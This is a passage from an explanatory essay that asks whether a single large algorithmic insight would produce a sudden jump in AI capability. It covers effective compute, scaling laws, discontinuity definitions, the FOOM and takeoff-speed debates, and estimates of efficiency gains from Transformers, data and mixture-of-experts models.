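# Why a large algorithmic insight might not cause a sudden jump in AI capability

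## What is the difference between a large insight and a sudden jump in capability?

Artificial intelligence improves when developers use more computing power and data, and when researchers find better methods. Most new methods help a little, but a few help enormously. The standard example is the Transformer, the 2017 neural network design that nearly all language models now use. Some people infer from such cases that a few deep insights drive progress, so the team that has the next one will suddenly have a system far more capable than anyone else's. The economist Robin Hanson, who doubts this, summarized the inference in his Overcoming Bias post *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*: "If one AI team finds a big lump, it might jump way ahead."

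There is some evidence that a single algorithmic insight can be large. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tries to account for the gains in training efficiency that language models made between 2017 and 2023. It puts the total at a factor of 3,360 over the LSTM, the older design that the Transformer replaced. The switch to the Transformer supplies a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data supplies another 3.7. Because these factors multiply, everything else on the list contributes a combined factor of only about 2.6. However, the team got these figures by training small models and extrapolating the curves across about five orders of magnitude, a step that one researcher calls heroic in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an article in Epoch AI's newsletter.

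Even if someone has a large algorithmic insight, a sudden jump in capability may not follow. An insight is the discovery of a better way of doing something, while a jump is a rise in measured capability well above a previously steady trend. The gains from a large insight can come gradually, over years in which developers build bigger and bigger models around it, and the trend may then show nothing unusual at the date of the discovery.

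### Compute, scaling laws and efficiency

Training a language model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts text well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs probably use more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that training compute for the models that use the most is growing about fivefold a year.

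More compute gives better models, and regularly enough that researchers fit curves to the relationship. Such a curve is a scaling law: it predicts a model's performance from its size, data and training compute. The usual yardstick is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a raw model predicts text before developers train it further to solve problems and follow instructions. Lower is better. The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted have the form

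L(C) = 1.9 + a·C⁻ᵇ

where C is training compute, a and b are constants that the experiments determine, and 1.9 is a floor that no amount of compute removes. As *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains, a scaling law holds for a given architecture and algorithm. A new method therefore has its own curve, and the distance between the two curves is a natural way to express how good the method is.

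If an old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance and a new one needs only C/f, the new method's efficiency multiplier, which papers call compute-equivalent gain, is f. A method with a multiplier of 10 needs 10²⁵ FLOP to match what the old method did with 10²⁶. A lab that still uses 10²⁶ FLOP with the new method gets the model that the old method would have produced with 10²⁷. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) counts as algorithmic progress either a fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability or a rise in the capability reached with a fixed amount of compute.

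Effective compute, which follows from the second reading, is training compute multiplied by the accumulated efficiency multipliers of the methods in use. The idea goes back at least to OpenAI's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which estimated that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments rose 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. The multipliers of separate methods do not simply multiply together. When Gundlach and colleagues combined a set of improvements, the total gain was 7.9-fold, though the product of the separate gains would have been 21.7-fold. They also define the multiplier as a function of C, since a method can be worth more at one scale than at another.

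The frontier is the set of the most capable AI systems at a given time, and compute alone does not determine which models belong to it. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

Effective compute grows quickly even in years without a famous discovery. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth from pretraining at over 10-fold a year, or over 30-fold with post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into a useful one. Nobody knows these rates precisely. One researcher's best guess, published in Epoch AI's newsletter, is that software improvements alone contribute about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

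Suppose a lab's effective compute grows 20-fold a year, and the lab finds a method with an efficiency multiplier of 10. Most researchers would be delighted to find one such method in their career. Whether it causes a sudden jump in capability depends on how we define a jump.

### What counts as a jump

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes a measure of progress substantially above what one would expect from extrapolating the past. It measures the size of a discontinuity by the number of years of past progress that would have brought the same improvement. The same gain may therefore equal ten years of progress on a slow trend but only a few months on a steep one.

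AI Impacts used computer chess as an example, finding a discontinuity in 2007 equal to a bit over five years of earlier progress. The ratings came from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard hardware. *Historic trends in chess AI*, the group's later review of the data, found a jump of four years and dated it to 2008. That jump combined a real software advance with a change of testing hardware. The association had moved some programs from a 1.2 GHz machine to a 2.4 GHz one just as a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took over the top of the list. Other rating lists, which kept their old hardware, also jumped at about that time, but by roughly 120 points less.

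Applying the definition takes judgment about how to extend the old trend line. The definition also excludes measures that start from zero. The first scooter of a new brand, for example, takes the number of such scooters from zero to one, which would count as infinitely many years of progress but is uninformative. AI Impacts thinks discontinuities of more than about ten years are rare among measures with an existing trend.

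New AI models can now be compared with past trends, because in late 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic published the pretraining loss of their models over several years. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes loss as a good tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. 机器之心 called an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 a marked leap over the company's best released one. Under the AI Impacts definition, the size of that improvement is little evidence of a sudden jump by itself, because loss had already been falling. A jump is measured by how far the new model's loss is from what the earlier trend predicted.

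Progress can be fast without breaking from its trend, though people often call both "sudden". Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares fast progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only slightly higher than its neighbour a millimetre away. The post discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. Even progress that fast could happen without a discontinuity.

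Progress can also speed up without a sudden jump. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. A lasting change in pace is a growth-rate change. A level shift is a one-time gain, after which progress continues at its old pace. A single efficient method would produce a level shift if nothing else changed.

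A sudden jump in capability is also easily confused with an early arrival date. A forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work) will arrive soon doesn't settle whether progress toward it will be gradual or sudden. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues for an early date and gradual progress, partly because developers will probably need each generation of systems to help make the next one safe. On this view, a sudden jump is dangerous whether it comes in 2027 or in 2060, because it could push capabilities beyond what the safety measures of the time can handle.

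### Where the dispute came from

Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued about this in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* outlines the exchange. Yudkowsky expected a rapid, local rise in one system's abilities, which he called "FOOM", and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him putting the timescale at weeks or hours. His scenario relies mostly on an AI that improves itself, but insight also plays a part. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, from November 2008, defines an insight as a chunk of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as Newton's calculus did. It suggests that programmers with insights into intelligence may gain discontinuous advantages over programmers without them. This definition covers how an idea helps the people who have it, but not how far or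 how soon it would move a measure of AI capability.

Hanson thought the important variable was lumpiness, meaning whether progress comes in a few big packages or many small ones. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces his sketch of a scenario he disbelieved, in which a small team with tiny resources finds one big innovation in AI software and then improves quickly. He disbelieved it because research on innovation finds that most of the value comes from many small advances, and he saw the same pattern in computer science. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he likened intelligence to living organisms and industrial economies, which progress through lots of little things and have no simple essence.

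Yudkowsky later offered AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his view. The program learned Go without human knowledge of the game and played better than its predecessors. Hanson replied that one big earthquake should barely change estimates of how earthquake sizes are distributed, though two big lumps in a row would be stronger evidence. He also proposed a test. If AI research were unusually lumpy, citations should be more concentrated in a few papers in AI than in other fields. He expected that they would not be.

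The argument took its present form in February 2018. AI Impacts published its page on discontinuity on the 23rd, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, published *Takeoff speeds* (2018) the next day. Grace (2018) introduced the AI Impacts page in *Will AI see sudden progress?* and remarked that Christiano had basically the same idea at the same time. Christiano expected a slow takeoff, which he defined in *Arguments about fast takeoff* as the economy doubling over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. His main reason was that a somewhat worse version of a technology usually comes first. When it was suggested that AGI might depend on some "secret sauce", he asked why it would. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

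Yudkowsky replied by questioning the choice of measure, which is a fair concern. Astral Codex Ten illustrates it with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. A minor journal notes some improvement on a benchmark in the year its IQ goes from 5 to 15, but everything in society changes in the year it goes from 66 to 200. The growth rate is the same throughout, and someone who later found the right quantity to plot would draw a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The absence of discontinuities in effective compute or loss is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because the consequences people care about can still arrive abruptly.

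### The "one algorithm" argument

Of the arguments AI Impacts collected in 2018, the one closest to the inference about insights is called "one algorithm". A simple technology may take only a few steps to discover, perhaps one, and if it is also valuable, each step should bring huge progress on some important measure. The argument is that intelligence may be simple in this way. It evolved fairly quickly, and some people find it conceivable that the mental moves needed to play Go cover most of what a large class of intellectual work requires.

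If researchers have not found the algorithm yet, the argument predicts a discontinuity when they do. But they may already have it in deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that all current systems use. In that case they mostly need to gather enough hardware, which we would ordinarily expect to produce continuous progress, although some people argue for a jump there too.

AI Impacts answered that society has invented many simple things, yet large discontinuities are rare, so simplicity cannot make them very likely. Claiming that intelligence would be simpler than anything society has invented requires a strong reason, and AI Impacts knew of none. It called the argument from simplicity weak, but said it would change its mind if someone showed both that intelligence is an unusually simple innovation and that very simple innovations tend to cause discontinuities.

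This reply is about probabilities. It wouldn't persuade someone who had a specific reason to think that a particular missing idea exists, and it doesn't explain why a simple, valuable idea wouldn't show up as a jump in the trend. Much of what has happened since 2018 does fit the version in which researchers already had the algorithm, or a good part of it, because language models have kept the Transformer and improved through compute, data and adjustments.

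Whether a large insight causes a sudden jump depends on what happens between the discovery and its effect on the trend. For the imagined lab's tenfold gain to cause a jump, it has to be large compared with the growth the trend would have brought anyway, which for this lab is 20-fold a year. The lab has to get the whole gain at once and at the scale of a frontier model. A gain that grows as the models grow, or that takes a year of test runs to confirm, would appear in the trend gradually. The lab also needs free hardware to train and run the new model. If the fear is that one lab pulls far ahead, its rivals must also fail to learn the method for long enough that the lead matters. If the fear is that the lead keeps widening, the method must also speed up later progress, because after a one-time gain progress continues at the old pace from a higher starting point.

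## How many months of progress is a more efficient method worth?

A method with an efficiency multiplier of 10 sounds enormous, but so is the trend it has to beat. To compare them, suppose effective compute normally grows by a factor of g each year. After t years of ordinary progress it has grown by a factor of gᵗ. A new method with efficiency multiplier m multiplies effective compute by m in one step, so the method is worth the number of years t for which gᵗ = m. Taking logarithms and converting years to months gives

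months = 12 × ln(m) / ln(g)

For the imagined lab, m is 10 and g is 20, so the method is worth 12 × 2.30 / 3.00, or about 9 months. The lab's next model would be as good as the one it would otherwise have trained nine months later. Under the AI Impacts definition, that is a discontinuity of about three quarters of a year. The group's two estimates for the jump in computer chess were four years and a little over five years.

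Because the formula is logarithmic, the months gained grow much more slowly than the multiplier m. At a pace of 20-fold a year, each doubling of m adds 2.8 months, whether it goes from 2 to 4 or from 500 to 1,000. A two-year jump would take a 400-fold gain (20²), and a five-year jump would take a gain of about 3 million-fold (20⁵). The 352-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues credit to the Transformer would be worth just under two years at this pace, assuming that all of it arrived at once.

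| Yearly growth of effective compute (g) | Worth of a 10-fold gain | Gain needed for a two-year jump | Gain needed for a five-year jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 12 months | 100-fold | 100,000-fold |
| 20-fold | 9 months | 400-fold | 3.2 million-fold |
| 50-fold | 7 months | 2,500-fold | about 310 million-fold |

Estimates of g vary a lot. This variation greatly affects our estimate of the gain needed for a long jump, but it does not greatly affect our estimate of how many months of progress a tenfold gain is worth.

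### How fast does effective compute grow?

The growth factor g combines growth in training compute with progress in software, meaning better algorithms and better data. The worked case's g of 20 could be a fivefold yearly increase in training compute, the rate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, times a fourfold yearly gain from software. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also guessed fourfold for software in 2025. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists his guess with two similar figures, a study's finding of about threefold a year and an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed for a fixed performance halves every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain a year.

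Software progress is hard to measure because labs increase their compute and improve their methods at the same time. Anson Ho and colleagues tried to separate the two in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 benchmark scores from 179 models into a single capability scale, then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in a family share a training recipe but differ in size, so compute should explain most of the difference between them. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units each time the natural logarithm of training compute rose by 1. After they subtracted compute's contribution to each frontier model's capability, the remainder rose by 0.297 units a year. Since exp(0.297 / 0.168) is about 6, they concluded that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

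The range around that figure is 1 to 50, mostly because the estimates for the Llama families differ. They are four- or fivefold a year for two of the families and 20-fold for the third, a result the team itself was suspicious of. When the team looked at the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

The same scale also gives a value for g as a whole. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year and the average slope is 0.168, so g is exp(0.55 / 0.168), or about 26. At that rate, a tenfold gain is worth a little over 8 months. Using the slope from Llama 2 lowers g to about 16 and using the slope from Llama 3.1 raises it to nearly 100, but the value of a tenfold gain only falls from 10 months to 6.

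Other estimates of software progress are even further apart. The survey in Epoch AI's newsletter found figures from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Some researchers pick a capability level and plot how the compute needed to reach it falls over time, often from only a handful of points. This has occasionally produced absurd results, such as 30,000-fold a year. Others fit a statistical model of compute, capability and time, so their answer depends on whether they assumed the right relationship. According to the survey, none of the estimates fully captures progress in post-training. Its best guess for software is tenfold a year. Combined with fivefold growth in training compute, that makes g about 50, with a range from 10 to 250. The imagined lab's method would then be worth 7 months, with a range from 12 months down to 5.

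Most of these estimates are open to a criticism from Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), which points out that a lab decides how much compute to use after it has seen how good its algorithms are. If labs give more compute to better algorithms, a statistical model will attribute some of the algorithms' gains to compute and underestimate software progress. If better algorithms lead labs to use less compute, the model will overestimate it. The Epoch AI newsletter, whose writer had co-produced one of the estimates, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and said that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho and his colleagues avoided part of the problem by comparing models within a family, but their result depends on three families.

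A better approach would be to run experiments, as Patel and Han (2026) did on a small scale in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took a public model recipe and a public data collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on different combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At that scale, six years of better data gave a 12-fold efficiency gain, and better model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold, or slightly less than twofold a year. If compute also grew fivefold a year, g would be about 9, and a tenfold gain would be worth about a year.

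This estimate is probably too low for a frontier lab. Patel and Han could test only public methods, and they left out post-training. They also think model research mainly helped by making much larger training runs possible, which small experiments can't show. But they suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, so the data gain might shrink at the frontier.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of the compute used for Anthropic's models have typically been too high. Outside researchers use such estimates to work out software progress, so if they overestimate the compute behind recent models, they underestimate how efficient recent methods are. The LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that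 many of its models used "considerably less" than 10²⁶ FLOP, and adds that the count includes post-training. Another user replied that the claim covers only most of the year's models, so the largest ones may have used more.

According to Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. But this money also pays for experiments and for running models for customers, so we can't tell from it how fast individual training runs are growing. If they are growing slowly, most of Anthropic's g must come from software.

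### The trend itself can change pace

The value of g changes over time, although the formula treats it as a constant. On the Rosetta Stone scale, frontier capability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. Converting these rates with the average Llama slope gives a g of about 8 before the change and about 60 after it. The same tenfold gain would have been worth 13 months of progress before the change and 7 months after it.

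The pace of improvement in OpenAI's pretraining loss has changed much more sharply. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) looked at 13 OpenAI models that the company had tested on a fixed sample of its own code. The logarithm of perplexity, another way of expressing loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. An improvement of 0.022 is therefore worth a year of progress on the old trend, but less than two months on the new one. Whether such an improvement counts as a jump depends on which trend we extend.

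The multiplier also depends on how we measure it. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. A method that only improves that stage would have a multiplier of 1 if we measured it by loss, however much it improved the finished model. So m and g have to come from the same measure.

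METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as in the year before. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that software progress must have sped up by more than that, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times, because training compute, the other factor, did not speed up with it.

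In the worked case, doubling the speed of progress means squaring g, from 20 to 400. If training compute still grows fivefold a year, software progress has to rise from fourfold to 80-fold a year. That is 3.2 times as fast on a logarithmic scale, slightly above Cotra's range. The lab's tenfold method would then be worth 4.6 months of progress instead of 9. When the trend is faster, the same insight is a smaller departure from it.

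### Insights that are already in the trend

The conversion so far treats the new method as an addition to g, which is often wrong because g already includes the better methods that researchers find every year. Someone who predicts that effective compute will grow 20-fold next year and that a big insight will add another factor of 10 may be counting the same research twice.

Suppose the imagined lab's effective compute normally grows 20-fold a year, with a factor of 5 from training compute and 4 from software. If the tenfold method comes in addition to the usual software gains, effective compute grows 5 × 4 × 10 = 200-fold that year, and the lab is 9 months ahead of trend. But the method might replace the usual gains, because the lab's researchers spent their time and experiments on it and it made their smaller ideas redundant. Then effective compute grows 5 × 10 = 50-fold, which is 2.5 times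 the usual growth, and the lab is less than 4 months ahead. If software normally contributes 10-fold a year, as Epoch AI's newsletter guesses, a method that replaced the usual gains would not put the lab ahead of trend at all.

The answer for most methods should lie between the two. We know that improvements overlap, because Gundlach and colleagues got much less from combining several than their separate gains would suggest. It is less clear how much a very large insight would reduce the gains from other improvements.

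In Patel and Han's experiments, six years of public changes to model recipes added up to a 3.7-fold efficiency gain. A single new algorithm worth 10-fold would be far outside that pattern, but it might still only match what a lab's whole software effort, including data and post-training, achieves in an ordinary year. The relevant comparison is with everything that contributes to the trend, though people impressed by an algorithmic discovery often compare it with other algorithmic discoveries instead.

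The 2026 break in OpenAI's loss may be a case of this. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it finally succeeded, two years of ordinary research reached its models at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud, a model from around the date of the break, in much the same way. If this is right, the flat years understated how fast OpenAI's methods were improving, and the steep part includes the progress missing from those years. Someone who extended the trend from the flat years alone would mistake this delayed progress for a breakthrough. gw doesn't claim that this explanation is definitely true, only that other explanations should have to beat it.

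### From months to ability

AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* that a tenfold increase in effective compute improves a model by about one human standard deviation. For a normally distributed skill, one standard deviation is the gap between the average person in a group and someone who outperforms about 84% of the group.

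Greenblatt based this estimate partly on exams with a known spread of human scores. GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute, or 0.7 to 1 standard deviation per tenfold increase. He also compared three of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-preview, o1 and o3, on programming contests and on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. Each was about one standard deviation better than the one before. OpenAI had said that o3 used 10 times the compute of o1, and Greenblatt thought the step from o1-preview to o1 was probably similar.

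He attaches "big error bars" to the estimate, with good reason. If the tenfold figure for o3 covers only the compute used for reinforcement learning, total training compute rose by less, and a tenfold rise in the total would be worth more than one standard deviation. Models also do unusually well on exams and contests, so a tenfold rise could be worth less on other work.

If the estimate is right, the imagined lab improves by 1.3 standard deviations in an ordinary year, and its new method adds 1. If the method replaces the year's other software progress, the net gain is only 0.4. A jump equal to two years of progress would be about 2.6 standard deviations, enough to go from the middle of a group to roughly the top 1 in 200. That would be alarming, but it would require a 400-fold gain. A tenfold gain is clearly noticeable, but the lab's customers have seen improvements of that size in less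 than a year without any special discovery.

A tenfold efficiency gain may not always add the same amount of ability. If it added three standard deviations at some higher level, the method would still be worth 9 months of progress, but models would improve much more in those 9 months.

### When a method has no finite multiplier

The conversion requires measuring m, the efficiency multiplier. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes how a company would probably do this. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The scaling curve for its 2025 algorithms shows that they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match that model, so the multiplier is about 3. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains come from calculations like this. The multiplier can depend on the size of the run, since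 some methods give larger gains at larger scales.

The calculation only works if the old curve reaches the new model's performance somewhere, and it may not. For example, the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted never go below a loss of 1.9. If a new method reached a loss of 1.8, no amount of compute would let the old methods match it, so its multiplier and the number of months would both be infinite.

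A less extreme method could have a finite multiplier that is still misleading. Suppose a new method makes each doubling of compute twice as valuable, so an improvement that would have taken 100 times the compute under the old method takes only 10 times. Measured against the past trend of 20-fold a year, the gain is 100-fold, or 18 months of progress. Taking m from the new curve and g from the old one would give 9 months, which understates the jump by half. The steeper the new curve, the larger this gap. An advance worth many years of progress on the old trend could therefore look like a modest efficiency gain to researchers who had already switched to the new method.

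In these cases it is better to measure ability directly than to use effective compute. On the Rosetta Stone scale the frontier has risen by 0.55 units a year, so a model 1.1 units above the trend would be two years ahead of it, even if no amount of compute could have produced that model with the old methods. But the scale is built from existing benchmarks, so if a new method let models do something that none of those benchmarks test, the score might hardly move.

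## Do the largest algorithmic gains arrive all at once?

The imagined lab gets nine months ahead only if its method delivers the full tenfold gain in the first large model it trains. Some methods do this, with about the same multiplier for tiny and huge models. Other methods are scale-dependent, meaning their multiplier changes with the amount of training compute. If the multiplier grows with compute, the gain arrives gradually as labs train bigger models.

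The main evidence that large gains can come this way is a set of experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a study of hundreds of published models, had estimated that better methods made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team wanted to find the inventions behind that number.

### Small changes in small models

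The team began with a Transformer of only 3.6 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The largest gain in compute efficiency, 1.87-fold, came from doing normalization, a step that keeps the signals inside the network in a manageable range, before the main computation in each layer instead of after. A better optimizer, the rule for adjusting the parameters, gave a 1.67-fold gain. A newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44-fold, and a newer activation function, the nonlinear step inside each layer, gave 1.17-fold. Changing how the size of the adjustments varies over training made a difference of less than 5%.

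The gains also overlapped. For four changes that researchers adopted after 2017, the product of the separate gains is 3.55-fold, but a Transformer with all four was only 1.33 times as efficient as one with none. The 7.9-fold gain mentioned earlier, against a predicted 21.7-fold, comes from the same kind of comparison with the switch from the LSTM included. Removing one component from a modern Transformer can exaggerate that component's value. Gundlach's team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run far worse than the original Model T because the engine wouldn't suit the other parts. Anyone who judged engines by this test would overestimate how much they had improved.

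Adding published estimates for things the team did not test, such as better training data, brought the total to about 76-fold, which was still 290 times too small.

### How the Transformer's lead grew

The team then checked whether the missing gains appear only at larger scales. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. An LSTM reads a text in order and keeps a running memory, while a Transformer can draw directly on every earlier word. The team tuned each family separately and fitted a scaling law to its best results, using runs of at least 10¹⁶ FLOP.

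The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. By extrapolating the curves, the team estimated a gap of about 77-fold at the compute developers used in 2017 and 352-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023. They used the 352-fold gain in their final tally, which counts the 2022 change in scaling laws separately. The four smaller changes and the better optimizer each gave roughly the same gain at every scale the team tested.

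The Transformer's lead grows because its scaling law is steeper. In the formula given earlier, the part of the loss above 1.9 falls as C⁻ᵇ, and b is 0.093 for the Transformer but only 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C raised to the power 0.093/0.067, which is about 1.39. The multiplier is the LSTM's compute divided by the Transformer's, so it grows as

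f(C) ∝ Cᵖ, with p = 0.093/0.067 − 1 ≈ 0.4

With p at 0.4, each tenfold increase in compute makes the Transformer's advantage about 2.5 times larger.

### One insight can look like steady progress

Gundlach's team assumed that the compute behind notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, the Transformer's multiplier grows by 4.1 to the power 0.4, or about 1.8-fold, every year, even if nobody invents anything new. The team's own extrapolation is a little lower, at 1.6-fold. Someone who compared each year's models with an LSTM would see steady software progress and might credit it to a stream of new ideas, even though the same models would show no progress over ordinary Transformers of the same size.

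*Algorithmic progress in language models* put the Transformer's gain at 7.2-fold, with a range of 3.3 to 45.7, or nearly two years of typical progress. The study found no clear slowdown after developers had adopted the Transformer, although we might expect a burst of progress when it appeared and a slower pace afterward. The Transformer's advantage may have kept growing as models grew, which would explain the lack of a slowdown.

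On this account, much of what people call algorithmic progress depends on spending more on compute. The team estimates that all the methods together give a gain of about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, compared with 3,360-fold at the scale of 2023.

Suppose the imagined lab's method works the same way, with a multiplier of 3 at the size of today's largest runs and a p of 0.4. A threefold gain is worth 4.4 months. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the multiplier grows 1.9-fold a year and reaches 10 in a little under two years. The lab still gets its nine months, but about half of them arrive gradually over that period, at 2.6 months a year. A graph of capability would show a small step followed by a slightly steeper line. The line might not get steeper, because the old trend probably already includes growing gains from earlier inventions of the same kind.

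### How much the evidence can support

A small error in the exponents becomes a large error in the estimated gain over the five orders of magnitude in compute between the LSTM runs and the 352-fold figure. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in each direction while keeping the curves fixed to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Their total gain of 3,360-fold fell to 485-fold in one direction and rose to 35,860-fold in the other. The size of the gain that grows with compute is therefore very uncertain, but the Transformer and the 2022 change in scaling laws still supplied most of the total in every variation.

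The LSTM may also have been a weak baseline. The team used a plain design of the kind that existed in 2012 and found very little published work on how to scale LSTMs well. They acknowledge that more careful tuning at every size might narrow the gap. Better settings nearly closed a similar gap for SGD, a simple optimizer that researchers long considered much worse than its rivals for training Transformers. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) describes a modified LSTM that reaches a lower loss than a Transformer for the same compute. So the experiments show that Transformers scale better than the LSTMs of the time, but they don't rule out that another network of that family could keep up.

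Better data is a rival explanation for the unexplained gains. Beren Millidge argues for it in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), although he sees signs that changes to algorithms have recently begun to matter more. Epoch AI's newsletter compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If software progress is tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not that different. The newsletter's writer thinks that better data and algorithmic gains that grow with compute both help to explain this. For progress in the year before the article, the writer favours data, because capabilities rose without much growth in training compute, and gains that depend on compute can't grow without it.

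If Patel and Han are right, the gain from data selection might also depend on scale, but shrink as models get larger. If better data did supply most of the missing gain, the smooth trend would reflect years of continuous work on data, which is no more sudden than a Transformer's lead growing year by year.

The experiments also measure only pretraining loss, so they leave out post-training. In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the research group Forethought says that reinforcement learning probably also works better at larger scales. Rewards can only reinforce a good answer if the model sometimes produces one, and a weak model may almost never do so. But Forethought found no conclusive evidence for this, and nobody has measured how the multiplier of a post-training method changes with compute the way Gundlach's team did for pretraining.

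An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another explanation for the same results. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because labs were scaling up and wanted such methods. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. This explanation seems plausible to me, though incomplete. If it is right, the next large insight need not follow the Transformer's pattern.

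### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models show the same pattern, though less clearly. They divide part of each layer into many sub-networks, called experts, and a learned router sends each piece of text to only a few of them. Unlike a dense model, which uses all its parameters every time, a mixture-of-experts model can hold many more parameters without doing more arithmetic per word. Gundlach's team did not test this design and used a constant twofold gain from earlier research instead.

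Other experiments suggest that the gain grows with training compute. For *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group trained more than 300 models and found that the advantage over dense models rises as a power of training compute. Their formula predicted that one design would have a more than sevenfold advantage at 10²² FLOP. To check this, they trained a model that uses 0.85 billion parameters at a time and a dense model with 6.1 billion on the same trillion tokens (word fragments) of text. The first model did at least as well with less than a seventh of the compute.

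The size of the gain is much less settled. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski et al., 2024) estimated a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP, rising past 40-fold at 10²⁵. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025), by several of the same researchers, also found that the gain grows with scale, but its example was a 40% saving at 10²⁰ FLOP, or only 1.7-fold. Part of the difference may come from expert size, since the earlier study let the experts shrink and the later one kept them at full size.

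Even under the larger estimate, the multiplier grows slowly. A doubling over five orders of magnitude of compute gives an exponent p of about 0.06, so if compute grows fivefold a year, the multiplier rises by about 10% a year. Most of the design's gain would arrive as soon as a lab adopted it at large scale.

Researchers have also been wrong about whether an algorithm's advantage grows or shrinks with scale. In 2022 Clark and colleagues concluded that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models shrinks with size, and that dense models eventually win. Krajewski and colleagues traced this to Clark's team having trained every model on the same amount of text, which leaves the larger ones undertrained. When they increased the amount of text with model size, the advantage grew too. This is a good reason to be careful with curves extended far beyond the experiments.

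### What if someone finds the method late?

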